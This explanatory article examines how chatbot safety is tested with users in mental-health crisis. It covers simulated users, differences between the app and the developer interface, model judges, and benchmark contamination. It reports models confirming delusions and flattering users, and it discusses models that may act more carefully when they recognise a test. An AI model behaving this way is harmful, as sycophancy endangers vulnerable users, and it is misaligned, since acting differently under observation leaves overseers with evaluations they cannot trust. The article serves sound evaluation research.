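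With deluded users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. One of the smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, suggested outside help in the last four turns of 66% of conversations with users who were only distressed, but 22% of those with deluded users. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help more often when the user was deluded.

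When the researchers asked the weaker models to assess users' distress before replying, the models recognised moderate distress in 88% to 99% of the deluded users' final messages, nearly as often as with the other users, but they still confirmed delusions. Having a model check for a delusion and then write itself advice on how to reply helped more, but the models were often bad at checking. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed.

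The study also found that the longer a model had gone along with a deluded user's premises, the less often it suggested help (a correlation of −0.44). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder to intervene later. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because a model that handles delusions badly may both accept the premises and fail to suggest help, without one causing the other. How quickly the user's distress grew made no detectable difference. But every conversation was 16 turns long, so the fastest and slowest versions differed little, and neither resembled a crisis that develops over months.

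Simulated conversations also let researchers test fixes cheaply. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic reminders to stay grounded, a single safety instruction at the start, and no intervention. Over 12 turns with nine simulated characters, the reminders lowered the score for endorsing unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. The single instruction worked about as well, perhaps because its effect had little time to fade in 12 turns.

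### The developer interface and the app

Most of these tests use the developer interface, which lets software send messages to a model automatically. The public uses an app, where the company can add its own system prompt and filters, and sometimes switch a sensitive conversation to another model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether using the developer interface rather than the app makes a difference.

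Researchers, most at Princeton University, took 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages and had Kimi K2 talk to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the developer interface and the ChatGPT app. They collected 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the app conversations, research assistants copied every message between the models by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

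GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in the app, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved somewhat worse in the app. So researchers can't test a model through the developer interface and then adjust the result by a fixed amount to estimate how it behaves in the app.

In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more common as the conversation went on. An average over the whole conversation, or a test that stopped at turn four, would have hidden this difference.

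Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early October results for GPT-5 with Paech's from mid-August, which used the same 14 opening messages and the same developer interface. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, which may explain the reversal. If so, the test detected a real improvement, but anyone relying on the August scores would not have known they were out of date.

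The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The researchers also used temporary chats, which leave out memory, so even their tests in the app differed from what a long-time user would experience.

### Whether a model can play a person in crisis

A simulated user has to express roughly the intended level of risk, and models seem fairly good at this. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk in simulated conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read some of the conversations and rated each user's risk without relying on the test's own labels. In 71.6% of 208 cases, their ratings matched the level the researchers had specified, and nearly all the others were one level off. Aquilina and colleagues had two raters trained in clinical psychology check their simulated messages,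 and found high agreement on the level of distress (a kappa of 0.81) but less on whether the user was deluded (0.57).

It is harder to make simulated users sound like real people. The clinicians found their style only "somewhat realistic", with a median of 3 out of 5, and one simulated user refused to play the part. Companies train models to be careful about suicide, which makes them poorly suited to this role. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people with experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorders rated simulated patients above the midpoint for realism, but they disagreed about how natural the language was.

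It is also unclear what clinicians should compare the messages with. *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, while people tend to write to chatbots much more directly. The paper also warns that simulated users may reproduce stereotypes of the people they represent.

Readers can misjudge how realistic a message is. Huang and colleagues used models to rewrite users' messages for their benchmark, then asked seven people to pick the real message from pairs of real and rewritten ones. For rewrites that passed the benchmark's naturalness check, people chose correctly only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They apparently found the rewrites more convincing than the real messages. A simulated user could therefore seem realistic to judges and still behave unlike real users. *PSI-Bench* (2026) instead compares simulated depression patients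 directly with human ones, and finds differences that earlier work had paid little attention to.

Another problem is that a simulated user that has to complete 20 turns can't leave, even though ending the conversation may be the best possible result for someone in crisis. In one of the Princeton conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line after GPT-5 had repeatedly suggested getting help. It then reported that it was in an ambulance, and later that it had arrived at the hospital, but it kept chatting throughout, when a real person might have put the phone down.

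The tests are still useful despite these doubts. If a model tells a simulated user to stop taking medication, that is a bad reply whether or not the user was convincing. A good score is harder to interpret, because the model may have done well only with this kind of user. *SimAI* (2026), a recent attempt to build more faithful simulated patients, acknowledges that its safety findings depend on how valid the simulator is.

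### Whether models notice the test

A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than it would with a real person. In September 2026, OpenAI listed such awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. The company counts cases where the model's written reasoning mentions how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This count would miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. The tests also mostly cover software work, so they don't show how often the model recognises that a user in distress is simulated.

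A model may recognize simulated users because they escalate too neatly. If it has seen many conversations move from small talk to suicide in exactly twelve turns, it could learn the pattern. A replay test removes this clue because a real person wrote the user's messages, but the earlier replies may not sound like the model's own, which could also reveal the test.

Researchers can measure how obvious a simulation is by asking another model to tell it from the real thing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this test on simulated coding sessions. Given one real session and one simulated one, the judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same test would be easy to run on conversations with simulated users. If a model could nearly always spot the simulated conversations, a chatbot's good score in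 them would deserve less trust.

### How far model judges agree with clinicians

People can't read thousands of long conversations for every new model, so most tests use AI models to judge them. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, the judge's safety ratings matched those of human raters fairly well, with scores between 0.72 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more. On empathy, the judge's scores were only 0.31 to 0.55, and the human raters agreed with each other no better. The study's main conclusions also held with two other models as judges.

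However, the human raters were two of the study's researchers and three graduate students in computer science, so these figures are weak evidence of agreement with clinicians. The judge also received at most three turns before the reply it was grading. That is enough to tell whether a reply suggests outside help, but the judge would not have the piano tuner's warning if he had last mentioned it ten turns before his question about the stage door.

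In the Princeton study, the two human assistants' grades for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. GPT-5 may have been a more consistent grader, since the assistants had little training and some of the behaviours overlapped. But agreement with inexperienced graders is a weak standard. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a better procedure for grading replies to users with psychosis. The researchers developed the grading criteria with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, measured how well human raters agreed, and built a set of consensus ratings to check model judges against.

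OpenAI has used both clinicians and automated grading, and the automated grading showed a much larger improvement. In October 2025 its experts found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in 677 difficult mental health conversations, according to OpenAI. On the automated test described earlier, desirable replies rose from 27% to 92%, which meant 89% fewer undesirable ones. The comparisons used different older models, and the automated test concentrated on known failures, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the automated judge was too lenient.

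Some errors matter less when the aim is to rank models. Huang and colleagues found that replacing their judge with either of two others left the ranking almost unchanged (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). One judge's biases therefore probably didn't determine the order, although all three judges could miss the same problems. In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, experts check the scenarios and the simulated conversations as well as the judge's verdicts. This is sensible because accurate verdicts can't make up for conversations that no real user would have.

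### Whether a public test stays useful

Once researchers publish a test, companies can train their models to pass it, either deliberately or because the test's text ends up in their training data. Huang and colleagues published their 969 opening messages in May 2026, along with the results of 22 models, but withheld 229 conversations of two to five turns. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, released that September, had the lowest failure rates on both the public messages and the withheld conversations, so their makers had not just taught them the answers to the public messages.

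This is encouraging, but the hidden conversations are short and come from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations as the opening messages. Success on them doesn't show that a model would do well after two hundred turns, or with users who write differently.

Companies can reasonably train a model to do what a test measures, since a model that stops flattering people because a benchmark penalises flattery is a better model. Training does harm when the model learns something peculiar to the test, such as being careful only with people who write like Kimi K2. Simulated users make memorising harder because they don't repeat themselves exactly, but each has habits that a model could learn. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem when testing GPT-6 Astra's resistance to deliberate attacks. In one set of tests, it took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.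 Testers could likewise hold back a few models to play the user, and replace them once companies had trained against them.

### What companies test now

OpenAI's earlier multi-turn tests graded the last reply in a fixed conversation. Some of these tests stopped being informative because models scored too highly, so the company added simulated users that try to draw out bad replies. It now grades every reply in the conversation. The table gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies, from its July 2026 system card.

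| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.5% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.9% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all three subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, had the lowest self-harm score in the table, below the two cheaper models in its family. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol in all three subjects.

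Like OpenAI's other tests of difficult cases, these don't measure ordinary use. The company calls the conversations extended but again doesn't say how many turns they have, so readers can't tell whether any approached the length of those in the court cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added the company's first tests specifically for users under 18. By September, the tests covered six subjects, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than Sol on all six.

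OpenAI also tests new models before release by replaying ordinary user conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of users' conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last reply in each with one from Sol, and had software label the results. It used only text conversations from users who allow the company to train on their data. From this test, OpenAI predicted that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall by roughly 40%, from about 0.03% of replies to 0.02%.

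OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again. The estimated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. The predicted fall in bad mental health replies is bigger than the typical error, but the company tested many categories without adjusting for how many it tested. At the threshold it used, about one category in ten would appear to change by chance.

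This method comes closer than any simulation to measuring how often ordinary users would get a bad reply from an unreleased model. It is weaker for long conversations because GPT-5.5 had already written everything except the last reply. If Sol were more likely to tell a piano tuner that a coincidence was striking, the test would not show how that affected the next 299 turns. The average also gives little weight to very long conversations unless they make up a large part of the sample.

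Anthropic's recent reports show why it matters which version of a product a company tests. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were in some respects worse than earlier models at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, though it gave undesirable replies to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the website's system prompt again improved the model's behaviour.

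A system prompt is a quick and practical fix, but it protects only people who use the product that contains it, and another company's app may run the same model without those instructions. A system prompt may also lose influence as a conversation grows, so a company that relies on one should test it after several hundred turns as well as near the beginning.

### What governments have asked for

In 2025 the US Congress held five hearings that covered the risks chatbots pose to mental health, according to Moore and colleagues. They also report that 42 states demanded that AI companies safeguard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs".

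Such a demand may or may not lead to tests of long conversations, depending on what a regulator accepts as evidence. A company could send a model a thousand single prompts about delusions, report a score of 99% and say that it had tested for delusional outputs. Requiring a minimum number of turns would rule that out, but a company could meet the requirement with 200 turns about recipes followed by one question about suicide, which would reveal little about delusional spirals.

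A more useful rule would make companies publish the length of their test conversations, who or what played the user, and whether they tested the app or only the developer interface. Because a model can change within weeks under the same name, they should also give the test date and repeat the test after major updates. Outside testers could then run conversations the company had not seen. Publishing the number of turns would take almost no effort and would make the scores companies already report much easier to judge.
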